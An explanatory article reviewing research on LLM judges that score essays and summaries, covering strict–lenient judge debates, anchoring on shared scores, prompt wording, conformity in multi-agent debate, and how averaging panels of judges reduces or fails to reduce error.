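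Agreement between the judges was a poor guide to how close their scores were to the human ones. The two Qwen3.5 27B judges ended 0.002 points apart on the essays, but their average was nearly 1.2 points below the human average. The smaller Qwen model's judges started a full point apart and were within a tenth of a point after one exchange. Gemma 3 4B's judges stayed about 0.6 points apart in every round, and their average remained close to the human one. The Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 3 12B judges converged gradually, the 27B pair near the human average and the 12B pair well below it. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted the Qwen3.5 27B pair most, with an RMSE of 1.281, and the Gemma 3 4B pair least, with an RMSE of 0.600.

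The same developer would have been right about the ranking. Qwen3.5 27B's pair had a rank correlation of 0.527 with people on the essays, almost the same as its plain judge, while Gemma 3 4B's pair reached only 0.295. Most of the Qwen pair's error was a common shift of nearly 1.2 points. Removing that shift, again by subtracting squares, reduces the RMSE from 1.281 to roughly 0.5, well below the plain judge's 0.938. Removing the bias of GPT-4o-mini's pair leaves an RMSE of about 0.6, which is still worse than its plain judge's uncorrected 0.518. The pair's rank correlation was also lower, at 0.315 compared with 0.516 for the plain judge, so the debate had made the ranking of the essays worse too.

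### Models that depart from the average

The next table gives each model's RMSE in the four arrangements.

| | Plain solo judge | Strict–lenient pair | Neutral pair | Numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays: GPT-4o-mini | 0.518 | 1.207 | 0.537 | 1.152 |
| Essays: Gemma 3 4B | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.635 | 0.656 |
| Essays: Gemma 3 12B | 0.643 | 0.922 | 1.035 | 1.316 |
| Essays: Gemma 3 27B | 0.528 | 0.526 | 0.512 | 0.703 |
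| Essays: Qwen3.5 9B | 0.640 | 1.077 | 0.814 | 1.187 |
| Essays: Qwen3.5 27B | 0.938 | 1.281 | 0.864 | 1.227 |
| Summaries: GPT-4o-mini | 1.093 | 1.664 | 1.310 | 2.016 |
| Summaries: Gemma 3 4B | 0.460 | 0.469 | 0.429 | 0.556 |
| Summaries: Gemma 3 12B | 0.575 | 0.490 | 0.461 | 0.634 |
| Summaries: Gemma 3 27B | 0.414 | 0.457 | 0.424 | 0.873 |
| Summaries: Qwen3.5 9B | 0.750 | 0.831 | 0.763 | 0.833 |
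| Summaries: Qwen3.5 27B | 0.799 | 0.969 | 0.734 | 1.054 |

On essays, the strict–lenient debate left the error of Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B practically unchanged (p = 0.69 and 0.85), but the 4B model's rank correlation dropped from 0.409 to 0.295. The other four models became clearly less accurate.

The loss on summaries depends much more on one model. GPT-4o-mini's RMSE rose by 0.57, nearly three quarters of the total increase across the six models. Without that model, the average RMSE would have risen from 0.600 to 0.643. Song and colleagues write that a few outliers don't drive the overall finding, which holds for the essays but is hard to accept for the summaries.

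Gemma 3 12B departs from the average in two ways. On summaries, its strict–lenient pair had a lower error than its plain judge (0.490 against 0.575) but ranked the summaries much worse (a correlation of 0.294 against 0.415). On essays, conferring worsened the results more with two neutral judges than with a strict and a lenient one. Qwen3.5 27B is also an exception, because its neutral pair beat its plain judge on both measures in both tasks.

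### Shared numbers as anchors

Before they ran the experiment, Song and colleagues considered the numbers that the judges exchange and the judges' roles as two possible explanations for the loss of accuracy. The first comes from research on human judgement. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25% on average, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%. Psychologists call this pull towards a number one has just seen, even an irrelevant one, anchoring.

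LLM judges also respond to earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt labelled the text a revision and gave the attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the models gave lower scores with this information than without it. The drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

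The size of the prior score seemed to matter little, at least in the most closely examined case. GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt also included a prior score. Prior scores from 1.0 to 3.9 had nearly the same effect. The judge may have treated any prior score as a sign that the text had failed before. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the prior score from that of the attempt count that came with it, and since all the prior scores were low, it can't show whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

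*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) provides some evidence that a suggested score can raise a judge's score as well as lower it. Models reviewed 98 health research papers and scored them from 1 to 4, with and without a hint that gave the human experts' rounded score. In the main analysis, the hint corrected 31 of 68 scores that had been too low and 38 of 82 that had been too high, or 46% of each. The models weren't simply copying the hint, since when they were given every score from 1 to 4 in turn, their final score matched the supplied one only 32% of the time. The wording of corrected reviews also tended to change, with more praise where the score rose and fewer claims of novelty where it fell. In this case, though, the papers themselves supported the correction.

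If the strict and lenient judges influenced each other equally, their scores would meet at the midpoint. Anchoring can therefore explain the consensus being below the midpoint only if the strict judge's low score has more influence than the lenient judge's high one. In that case, hiding the numbers should bring the scores closer to the human level.

Hiding the numbers instead raised the average RMSE from 0.935 to 1.040 on essays and from 0.813 to 0.994 on summaries. The error increased in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task and fell slightly in the other two, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5 27B on essays. The gap between the judges' final scores also grew, from 0.176 to 0.385 points on essays and from 0.076 to 0.224 on summaries. Song and colleagues conclude that the numbers help the judges coordinate more than they mislead them.

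On essays, the lenient judge lowered its scores by an estimated 0.6 points, roughly the same amount with the other judge's scores hidden as with them visible. The strict judge had raised its scores slightly when it could see the lenient ones, but seems to have lowered them by about 0.16 when it could not. On summaries, hiding the scores was followed by a somewhat larger drop from the lenient judge, and the strict judge again went down instead of up. If these estimates are right, visible scores did act as anchors, mainly by keeping the strict judge's scores from falling, while written criticism was enough to lower the lenient judge's scores.

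Other features of the hidden-number condition could also have raised the error. Replacing every numeral removes figures as well as scores, so a comment pointing out that a summary gives the wrong number of casualties loses the numbers it is about. The printed revision prompts also list the criteria without repeating what each score from 1 to 5 means, so a judge that can't see the other's numbers has little information about how serious a criticism is. And each judge still had its own earlier scores, which could anchor it. The result is evidence against the other judge's numbers being the main cause of the low scores, but it doesn't show that these judges are free of anchoring.

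### Conferring without opposed roles

The neutral pairs test whether any exchange between judges makes their scores worse. On average, their error was close to the plain judge's, with an RMSE of 0.687 against the plain judge's 0.682 on summaries and 0.733 against 0.644 on essays. Gemma 3 12B accounts for about three quarters of the gap on essays. Without it, the essay averages would be 0.672 for the neutral pairs and 0.645 for the plain judge.

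The ranking worsened more than the error did. Rank correlation on essays fell from 0.504 for the plain judge to 0.451 for the neutral pair and 0.424 for the strict–lenient pair, so about two thirds of the drop occurred without opposed roles. Opposed roles therefore explain most of the downward shift on essays but perhaps only a minority of the loss in rank correlation. On summaries, the neutral pairs showed less than a quarter of the strict–lenient pairs' loss in rank correlation.

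The neutral pair is a limited test of conversation, though, because two copies of one model with the same prompt and a temperature of zero should give almost the same opening scores. Removing the roles therefore also removed most of the disagreement, so the comparison can't show whether the harm came from the strict role in particular or from settling any large disagreement.

It is also odd that near-identical judges changed their scores as much as Gemma 3 12B's did. The balanced prompt may have contributed, since no solo judge used it. Being asked to look again may also be enough to change an answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reconsider its answers to multiple-choice questions on which several copies of it had disagreed. It changed 37% of its answers without seeing any other copy's. Song and colleagues did not test a judge revising alone,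 so some of the drift in their debates may likewise come from repeated scoring and not from the other judge.

### Unequal instructions for revising

One possible but untested explanation is the wording of the revision prompts. For essays, both judges must check the other's points against the text, and both should keep their scores if the other side is unpersuasive. But the rest of the wording favours the strict judge. The strict judge *may* raise its score if it was too harsh, whereas the lenient judge *must* lower any high score that lacked evidence. The strict judge must not credit a strength it can't verify, while the lenient judge only has permission not to accept speculation or excessive criticism. The Korean originals, which the models read, have the same mix of permissions and commands.

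The summary prompts are more even, instructing the strict judge to raise scores where it was too harsh and the lenient judge to lower them where it was too generous. The strict judge's weight was also lower on that task, at 71% instead of 80%, as one would expect if the wording mattered. This is only weak evidence, because the two tasks also differ in language, genre and criteria. Since 71% is still far from an even split, uneven instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

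Unequal opening prompts can't directly account for these weights, because the weights start from the solo scores, which already reflect the cap on unsupported scores and the floor of 3. The prompts' effect on solo scores therefore doesn't explain why the lenient judge later moved so much further toward the strict judge's scores than the strict judge moved toward its own.

Evidence from single judges makes it plausible that a sentence or two could do this. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs grade 570 students' programming answers in a computer vision exam marked out of 35. Adding three sentences to the prompt made 14 of 17 open-weight models miss the human marks by at least 8 points on average. The first sentence called the model a harsh teaching assistant. The other two told it to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work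 and never to give partial credit if the code didn't run.

Habibullah and colleagues then tested the parts of the addition separately. On three models, the harsh label alone changed the average error by less than two points, while the label with both rules raised it to between 20 and 26. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" and keeping the two rules hardly helped. Mistral-Small-24B still missed by 25 points because it gave almost everybody zero. The ban on partial credit alone stopped two of the three models from grading. The rules about when to withhold credit caused the increase in error, and the revision prompts for the essay debate contain similar but milder rules. Rerunning the debate with prompts that require the strict judge to raise unsupported low scores and allow the lenient judge to lower high ones would show how much the wording matters.

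### A stronger response to criticism

Even with balanced instructions, judges might give more weight to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and changed only how they were presented. For example, they attributed an answer to an older model, or added a note that most earlier reviewers had found it unhelpful. Seven judges scored the altered answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by 0.69 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by 0.10. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.15. Song and colleagues used both models.

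Notes reporting that other reviewers disapproved of an answer had the strongest effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, for which Xu and colleagues give the detailed results, they lowered scores by 1.56 points. A note that most reviewers had *liked* the answer also lowered scores, by 0.46 points. Such notes did not sway human raters, who judged answers with and without them to be of equal quality.

A debate gives the lenient judge a critical report and the strict judge a favourable one. If judges react several times more strongly to the critical report than to the favourable one, the pair ends up below the midpoint. This would also explain why hiding the numbers didn't help, since the written criticism remains. It is also consistent with the results for neutral pairs, in which neither judge starts by looking for faults.

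But Xu and colleagues' results only partly match the essay debates. In their tests, Gemma 3 12B was more sensitive to unfavourable cues than GPT-4o-mini, whereas in the debates GPT-4o-mini drifted down more than twice as far. The tests also used questions with checkable answers, and notes that reported disapproval without giving a reason, while a strict judge in a debate gives reasons, some of them correct. A lenient judge that lowers its score because an essay has no conclusion is behaving as the designers intended, but its new score can still be further from the human score if the teachers noticed the same fault and forgave it.

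### Different models in the two roles

In all the debates so far, one model played both judges. Song and colleagues also combined different models and then swapped their roles.

| Strict judge | Lenient judge | RMSE, essays | RMSE, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B | 0.690 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.746 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 27B | 1.143 | 0.877 |

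No mixed pair did as well as Gemma 3 27B working alone with the plain prompt, which had an RMSE of 0.528 on essays and 0.414 on summaries. On summaries, three of the four pairs had a lower error than their weaker member working alone with that prompt, and on essays one pair matched its weaker member. A developer who knows which model is best would therefore do better to use it alone, but one who doesn't know might get a lower error from a mixed pair than from picking the wrong model.

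When Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3.5 9B swapped roles so that Qwen was the strict judge, the pair's error on essays rose from 0.746 to 1.143. This is what one would expect if the strict judge mostly determines the result, because Qwen is by far the less accurate of the two in that role. The two Gemma models don't follow this pattern. Gemma 3 12B is much less accurate than Gemma 3 27B as a solo strict judge of essays (an error of 0.908 against 0.584), yet the pair did slightly better when the smaller model was strict. Song and colleagues give only the errors of these mixed pairs and not their average scores, so the weight on the strict judge can't be calculated for them. Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that using different models doesn't remove the effect of the roles, but four pairs are too few to show what determines the size of that effect.

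### Limits of the experiment

On both tasks, the plain judges already scored below people, so any further drop made their scores less accurate. The same drop could improve accuracy on work that judges tend to overrate. Habibullah and colleagues saw this with single judges when they repeated their test on a machine learning exam. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 open-weight models gave too many marks, and the harsh instructions made seven models more accurate. A strict–lenient debate about research papers, which LLM judges often score too high, might likewise come closer to the human level than a plain judge does, but it could still rank the papers worse.

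Song and colleagues tested only one pair of roles. A critic and a subject expert, or two judges responsible for different criteria, would disagree about other things and might settle their disagreements differently. The researchers also fixed the debate at four rounds of revision and used only two judges, so no third, neutral judge could side with the lenient one.

None of the six models was a frontier model, and stronger ones may hold their positions better. In the computer vision exam, the harsh instructions raised the average error of GPT-5.5 from 2.4 to 4.4 marks out of 35, that of Claude Opus 5 from 3.5 to 5.2, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 1.9 to 2.8. These shifts are far smaller than those of most open-weight models. But the models graded alone in that exam, so the results don't show how a frontier model would respond to a strict judge's criticism.

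The two judges' final scores always counted equally, but weighting them differently would have made little difference because the judges had moved so close together by then. Counting only the lenient judge's final score would have raised the average on essays from 2.90 to about 2.99, still half a point below the human average. To keep the lenient judge's influence, a designer would have to combine the scores from the opening round, before either judge has read the other's comments.

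## What debate does in other evaluation systems

The strict–lenient debates produced lower scores and worse rankings than a single judge with a plain prompt. An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. In 2023, Chan and colleagues tested their system ChatEval and concluded that debate brings LLM judges' evaluations closer to people's, and that giving the judges different roles is essential to the improvement.

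### ChatEval's case for varied roles

The main test of ChatEval used 80 open-ended questions, each answered by both ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, another chatbot. Three people compared each pair of answers, and their majority verdict served as the reference. Two copies of one model, each with its own persona, discussed the same pairs over two rounds.

With ChatGPT as the model, accuracy rose from 53.8% for a single judge to 60.0% for the debate. With GPT-4, it rose from 61.3% to 63.8%. On 80 questions, these are gains of five questions and two. Even if the debate corrected five of ChatGPT's verdicts and spoiled none, the most favourable case, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. Under the same assumption, the probability for GPT-4's gain of two is 50%.

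The evidence that roles must differ is just as weak. When both copies of ChatGPT had the same role, accuracy was 53.8%, the same as a single judge's, and kappa was 0.25, compared with the single judge's 0.27. So the advantage of varied roles is again five questions, on one model. Changing the speaking order had nearly as large an effect. Three judges with different roles reached 60% accuracy when they spoke in turn and 55% when they spoke at the same time. More rounds of discussion brought no clear gain.

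Chan and colleagues also tested ChatEval on 360 chatbot replies that people had rated for four qualities. Debate raised the average Spearman correlation with the human ratings from 0.544 to 0.552 for ChatGPT and from 0.658 to 0.684 for GPT-4. But the correlation fell for some qualities, such as groundedness, where GPT-4's dropped from 0.774 to 0.722.

The review *When AIs Judge AIs* reports a much larger gain for ChatEval, roughly 10–16% over single-agent prompting. Those percentages come from a comparison with G-EVAL, an earlier single-model method that computes scores in its own way. The gain in Spearman correlation is 4% over Chan and colleagues' own GPT-4 judge, which used the same prompt template as the debaters.

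### A critic told to disagree

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses two of ChatEval's roles in a larger experiment. A judge scores two answers, and the higher score wins. A critic then criticises the judge's reasons and gives its own verdict, which its prompt encourages to be different. The judge may keep or revise its verdict. After three rounds, only the judge's verdict counts.

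The researchers tested whether a judge's verdicts changed when they reversed the order of the answers (position bias), lengthened one answer without improving it (verbosity bias), added a claim that most people preferred one of the answers (bandwagon bias), or asked the judge to reason through the task first (chain-of-thought bias). They measured each bias by the consistency rate, which is the share of pairs that receive the same verdict before and after the prompt is changed.

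The table gives consistency rates for one judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, on 480 pairs of answers. The rows with a critic show the rates after one round of debate.

| Critic | Order reversed | One answer lengthened | Majority claim added | Reasoning requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.736 | 0.728 | 0.795 |
| Same model | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
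| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.606 | 0.656 | 0.660 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.594 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.644 |

Ma and colleagues tried nine combinations of judge and critic, and consistency fell after the first round in all of them. This held for all four changes, both on these pairs and on a second collection of 439. Consistency did not recover significantly in further rounds. Stronger models also became less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 played both roles, its consistency under reversed order fell from 0.821 to 0.715.

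Ma and colleagues describe this as an amplification of bias, but a consistency rate measures instability, not the direction of a bias. When the order of the answers is reversed, consistency is 0 for a judge that always prefers the first answer and 0.5 for one that picks at random and so has no position bias. A fall from 0.772 to 0.594 could therefore mean a stronger preference for one position or more random verdicts.

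A critic told to disagree could easily cause the randomness. If it made the judge reverse a random 8% of its verdicts in each order, and there were no ties, consistency would fall from 0.772 to about 0.69 without any new preference for a position. At 21%, it would fall to about 0.59. Separating the two explanations would require counting how many of the changed verdicts favoured the first answer and how many the second. Consistency also differs from accuracy, since a judge that always picks the worse answer is perfectly consistent.

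#### A meta-judge and a debiased critic

Ma and colleagues compared debate with a meta-judge, a model that reads the independent judgments of several others and either selects one or writes its own verdict. GPT-4o-mini working alone had a consistency of 0.793 when the order was reversed. As a meta-judge reading four judgments, it reached 0.823 when it selected one and 0.819 when it wrote its own. Meta-judging brought no such general gain under the other three kinds of change. Across all settings, meta-judges were less consistent than single judges, typically by no more than 2%. No model in this arrangement is told to oppose a verdict, which may be why it avoids the sharp drop that followed the critic's first reply.

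The researchers also used PINE, a method that alters how a model processes the positions of texts in its prompt, to create a critic that cannot be influenced by the order of the answers. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under reversed order rose to 0.817 after one round and 0.831 after three. With a copy of itself as the critic, it had fallen to 0.667 and then 0.648. Llama 3.3 70B gained less, rising from 0.814 alone to 0.821 after three rounds, and on the second collection its consistency fell from 0.823 to 0.788.

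PINE may not account for all of GPT-4o-mini's improvement. The debiased critic was a different model, Qwen1.5-32B, and the experiment didn't include an unaltered copy of it in the same role. Adding the debiased model to the meta-judge's pool made little difference.

### Advocates, skeptics and a final judge

Some newer systems for scoring essays have debaters argue but not give scores. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an advocate describes an essay's strengths on one criterion, a skeptic replies with the essay's weaknesses, and a judge reads both and chooses the score. The judge also sees similar essays that people have already scored, ideally one for each point on the scale.

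Keramati and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out which ones helped. They tested each version on ASAP essays that at least one human rater had given the lowest or highest possible score on a criterion. The table shows how often each version came within one point of that score. Set 7 had 2,474 combinations of essay and criterion, but Set 8 had only 67.

| Version | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|
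| One judge for all criteria | 48% | 52% |
| One judge per criterion | 42% | 76% |
| Advocate, skeptic and judge | 58% | 64% |
| One judge for all criteria, with scored examples | 57% | 61% |
| One judge per criterion, with scored examples | 75% | 86% |
| Advocate, skeptic and judge, with scored examples | 80% | 88% |

The debate takes place separately for each criterion, so it should be compared with a system that uses one judge per criterion. Without examples, debate raised agreement by 15 percentage points in Set 7 and lowered it by 12 in Set 8. With examples, it raised agreement by about 4 points in Set 7 and about 3 in Set 8. The examples helped much more than debate did. Versions that give more extreme scores have an advantage in this test because every reference score lies at an end of the scale, and those versions may not be accurate on other essays.

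Keramati and colleagues examined 173 large errors, cases in which two human raters were within a point of each other but the system missed their average by more than a point. The system scored too low in 146 of them. Most often, the judge had adopted a misleading framing from the debate. This happened in 56 cases, and 50 of those scores were too low. In another 46 cases, the system scored too low because it mistook placeholders that hide names and dates for the pupil's errors. The researchers did not do the same count for a single judge, so the debate may not be why the errors were mostly low scores. But the skeptic always speaks last and the advocate can't answer, which might favor criticism.

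The judge also receives a confidence value for each debater, taken from the probability the model assigned to the first token of its message. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) compared many such values with another LLM's ratings of the arguments. On Set 7, the best one correlated at 0.38 with the overall quality of the advocate's arguments and at 0.21 with that of the skeptic's. Set 8 showed a similar gap. Confidence is therefore a particularly poor guide to whether a criticism is sound.

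*From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) assigns roles according to the parts of an argument. One agent proposes a score, another cites evidence from the essay, and another explains why the evidence supports the score. A rebuttal agent may agree or argue for a higher or lower score, and a judge decides. On 72 essays, 12 for each score from 1 to 6, the judge matched the human score in 20 cases, compared with about 12 expected from guessing.

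When a debate ended in a wrong score, the agents had often proposed and disputed scores without referring to the rubric. After the researchers rewrote the prompts to require references to the rubric, the system scored 29 of the same 72 essays correctly. The revision corrected 17 scores and made 8 correct ones wrong, a net gain that is significant in the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.036) but not in a two-sided one (p = 0.07). The experiment suggests that the wording of roles matters, but it can't show whether debate helps because it had no solo judge for comparison.

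*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) did compare several agents with a single agent. Using several agents raised weighted kappa from 0.57 to 0.59 without scored examples and from 0.72 to 0.75 with them. The share of exactly correct scores fell from 49.1% to 47.6% without examples but rose from 54.0% to 57.1% with them. As in the MADRAG system, examples helped far more than extra agents.

Creative writing is more subjective still. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had five people rate 200 short Persian literary texts on six qualities. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the texts, discussed their scores without assigned roles, and could revise them where they disagreed. Compared with a majority vote of the same three models, debate changed the rank correlation with people by between −0.02 and +0.06, depending on the quality. The correlation for attractiveness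 reached only 0.12. They conclude that debate brought no clear improvement. Unlike the strict–lenient debates, it did not make the ranking clearly worse either. They measured only rank correlation, which doesn't show whether the models' scores were too high or too low overall.

### Debate compared with a vote

A debate between several models can beat a single model just because it collects more answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated this effect from the effect of discussion. They had five copies of a model answer each question, then compared a vote on these first answers with a vote after debate. Six of the seven tests had checkable answers, in subjects such as arithmetic, logic and medicine. In the seventh, a subjective task, the models had to say which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

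| | Qwen2.5 7B, all seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B, preferences | Llama 3.1 8B, all seven tests | Llama 3.1 8B, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 47.7% | 62.0% | 44.4% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 48.7% | 72.4% | 49.7% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 49.7% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 50.7% | 67.6% | 52.7% |

On average, voting without debate did best. With Qwen, voting's whole lead over two rounds of debate came from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. With Llama, voting was ahead even without arithmetic. Debate was slightly better at predicting human preferences, but all the figures for that task were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

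Choi and colleagues explain the general result with a mathematical model. Suppose an agent's belief consists of six units of weight on the right answer and four on the wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one unit of weight to whichever answer each agent gives. On average, three of the answers are right and two are wrong, so the weights become nine and six, and the belief is still 60%. A single debate may raise or lower the belief, but its expected value doesn't change, which makes the process a martingale.

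A majority vote, by contrast, is more accurate than a single agent. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. Discussion before the vote makes the agents' answers less independent, so their errors are less likely to cancel out.

The model assumes that each agent gives every answer it reads the same weight, whether it is right or wrong. If strict and lenient judges likewise influenced each other equally, their average score would stay at the midpoint. Song and colleagues found that it fell well below the midpoint, which suggests that the assumption fails for those roles.

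### How readily models conform

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) also compared votes before and after debate, using ten groups of three models. The groups combined GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in different proportions, and all the questions had checkable answers. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, seven groups got worse and three improved. On school mathematics, four got worse and six improved.

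The largest loss, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, occurred in a group with one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral model. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up correct answers after reading the others' reasoning and tended to agree with mistakes they should have challenged. Such tests can identify harmful conformity because the right answer is known. When a lenient judge lowers an essay score, only a comparison with human scores can show whether the change was a mistake.

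Newer models don't always adopt each other's answers when they debate. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions without right answers. The models included Qwen3.8-27B and three versions of GPT-5.6. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies, depending on the group, when told to be friendly, and in 10–19% when told to be hostile. Yet in 92–97% of comparisons a model's final choice matched its first, so much of the expressed agreement and disagreement was a matter of tone.

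These models chose between fixed options, which can hide small changes of opinion. In a separate test, Qian asked Qwen3.8-27B how much it still agreed with its earlier statement after another model had objected. In 46 of 55 cases, its most likely rating dropped from complete to partial agreement, although it rarely changed its choice. On a five-point essay scale, a similar shift could turn a 4 into a 3. This may help explain why the lenient judges lowered their scores so readily, but the two experiments also used different models and instructions.

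### How far the findings can be reconciled

ChatEval and the strict–lenient debates conflict partly because the two studies measured different things. Pairwise comparisons and rank correlations stay the same when all scores shift by the same amount, so ChatEval's judges could have become much harsher during their discussions without affecting the published results. But this can't explain why debate raised GPT-4's average correlation with people by 0.026 on dialogue in ChatEval, while the strict–lenient debates lowered the six-model average on both essays and summaries.

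The kind of role could explain that difference. ChatEval's personas represent different perspectives and needn't push scores up or down. Choi and colleagues, who gave five copies of Qwen different professions, found some support for this idea. Debate reached 84.2% on medical questions, against 82.4% for a vote, but on school mathematics their best debate reached only 89.0%, against 93.7% for a vote. A role can also do harm without favouring low scores. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the critic opposed the judge whichever answer had won, and the verdicts became less stable.

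Judges with identical roles were no more accurate than a single judge in ChatEval, and Song and colleagues' neutral pairs, which also shared a role, were no better on average than a plain solo judge. The two studies disagree about what different roles add. Researchers could settle this by running ChatEval's personas on human-scored essays and reporting the average signed error as well as the correlation.

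ChatEval's claim that varied roles are essential depends on five questions and one model from 2023. Song and colleagues' experiment is much larger, so it is stronger evidence about strict and lenient roles, but it doesn't show that every set of personas is harmful.

Both studies combined the debaters' own verdicts or scores at the end, so the lack of a final judge can't explain why their results differ. A final judge might still improve a debate, because it can dismiss an unfounded criticism instead of letting it affect the average. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) tested a judge that weighs the quality of the arguments and falls back on a majority vote. This judge was more accurate than other decision methods on two multiple-choice tests with checkable answers, but its advantage shrank on legal and multi-step questions and with stronger models.

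Putting one model in charge can also reduce accuracy. When Choi and colleagues had a central agent combine the others' answers in every round, Llama's average accuracy was 57–61%, slightly below the 62% of a single copy working alone. In essay scoring, the final judge in *MADRAG* could reject the skeptic's arguments, and most of its large errors were still underestimates.

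## Panels of judges that do not confer

Judges that score separately can't lower one another's scores. In Song and colleagues' experiment, averaging the strict and lenient judges' solo scores on essays would have come closer to the human level than conferring did, but the average would still have been a third of a point too low.

### What averaging removes

A judge's error on an essay is its bias plus a part that varies from essay to essay and averages zero. When a panel's score is the average of its k judges' scores, the panel's error is the average of their biases plus the average of their varying parts.

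If the varying parts are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves σ²/k. The average bias contains no such division, so

RMSE² of the panel = (average bias)² + σ²/k

For example, if every judge is half a point too harsh and its other errors have a typical size of 0.8, one judge's scores have an RMSE of 0.94. Averaging four judges lowers the RMSE to 0.64, averaging sixteen lowers it to 0.54, and averaging a thousand lowers it only to 0.50.

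Biases cancel only if some judges are harsh and others lenient by a similar amount. In Sunkavalli's audit, only one of the twelve judges was lenient on the Brazilian essays. A panel of all twelve would score 88 points too low on average. Six of the twelve are closer to the human level on their own than the panel would be.

Calling one judge repeatedly helps even less, because its bias stays the same and its scores are already fairly consistent. Nine of Sunkavalli's judges gave reproducible scores with a single call, and the other three needed two.

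### The effective number of judges

The term σ²/k assumes that judges make unrelated mistakes. If the errors of every two judges have a correlation of ρ, the sum of k errors contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ². The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) ÷ k

Setting this equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent judges, and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

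n = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

When ρ = 0, the panel is equivalent to k independent judges, and when ρ = 1, it is equivalent to one. As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 no panel is equivalent to more than two independent judges.

Since correlations ignore constant shifts, a panel can have a high effective number and still be far too harsh.

On the Brazilian essays, both problems occur together. Sunkavalli's variance components and the judges' individual errors can be used to estimate the whole panel's accuracy. Once each judge's bias is removed, about 83% of the remaining error variance is common to all twelve, which makes them equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges. Their average would have an RMSE of roughly 171 points, better than the typical single judge (191) but worse than Nova 2 Lite or Llama 4 Maverick alone (165 each). The 83% overstates how alike the judges are,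 because a mistake in an essay's human reference score appears as the same error in every judge.

### Nine judges and 32 judges

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.391, so

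n = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18

Five judges were already worth 1.96, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth 2.6.

On 51 of the 1,000 items, all nine judges were wrong. If they had erred independently, even one such item would have been unlikely. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these items and different ones on the other 22. About half of the wrong answers on the 51 items were "contradiction", although that was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. A vote can't remove a tendency to see contradictions when most of the judges share it, and the same is true of severity, which is a different bias.

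Whether this task is subjective is debatable. The judge classifies a relation between sentences and doesn't rate quality, so no answer is harsher than another. But people often disagree about the relation, and Kohli deliberately included many disputed items. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the items. On the rest, a "wrong" judge may have picked an answer that many people also chose. The judges' errors overlapped even on those 179 items, where the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges.

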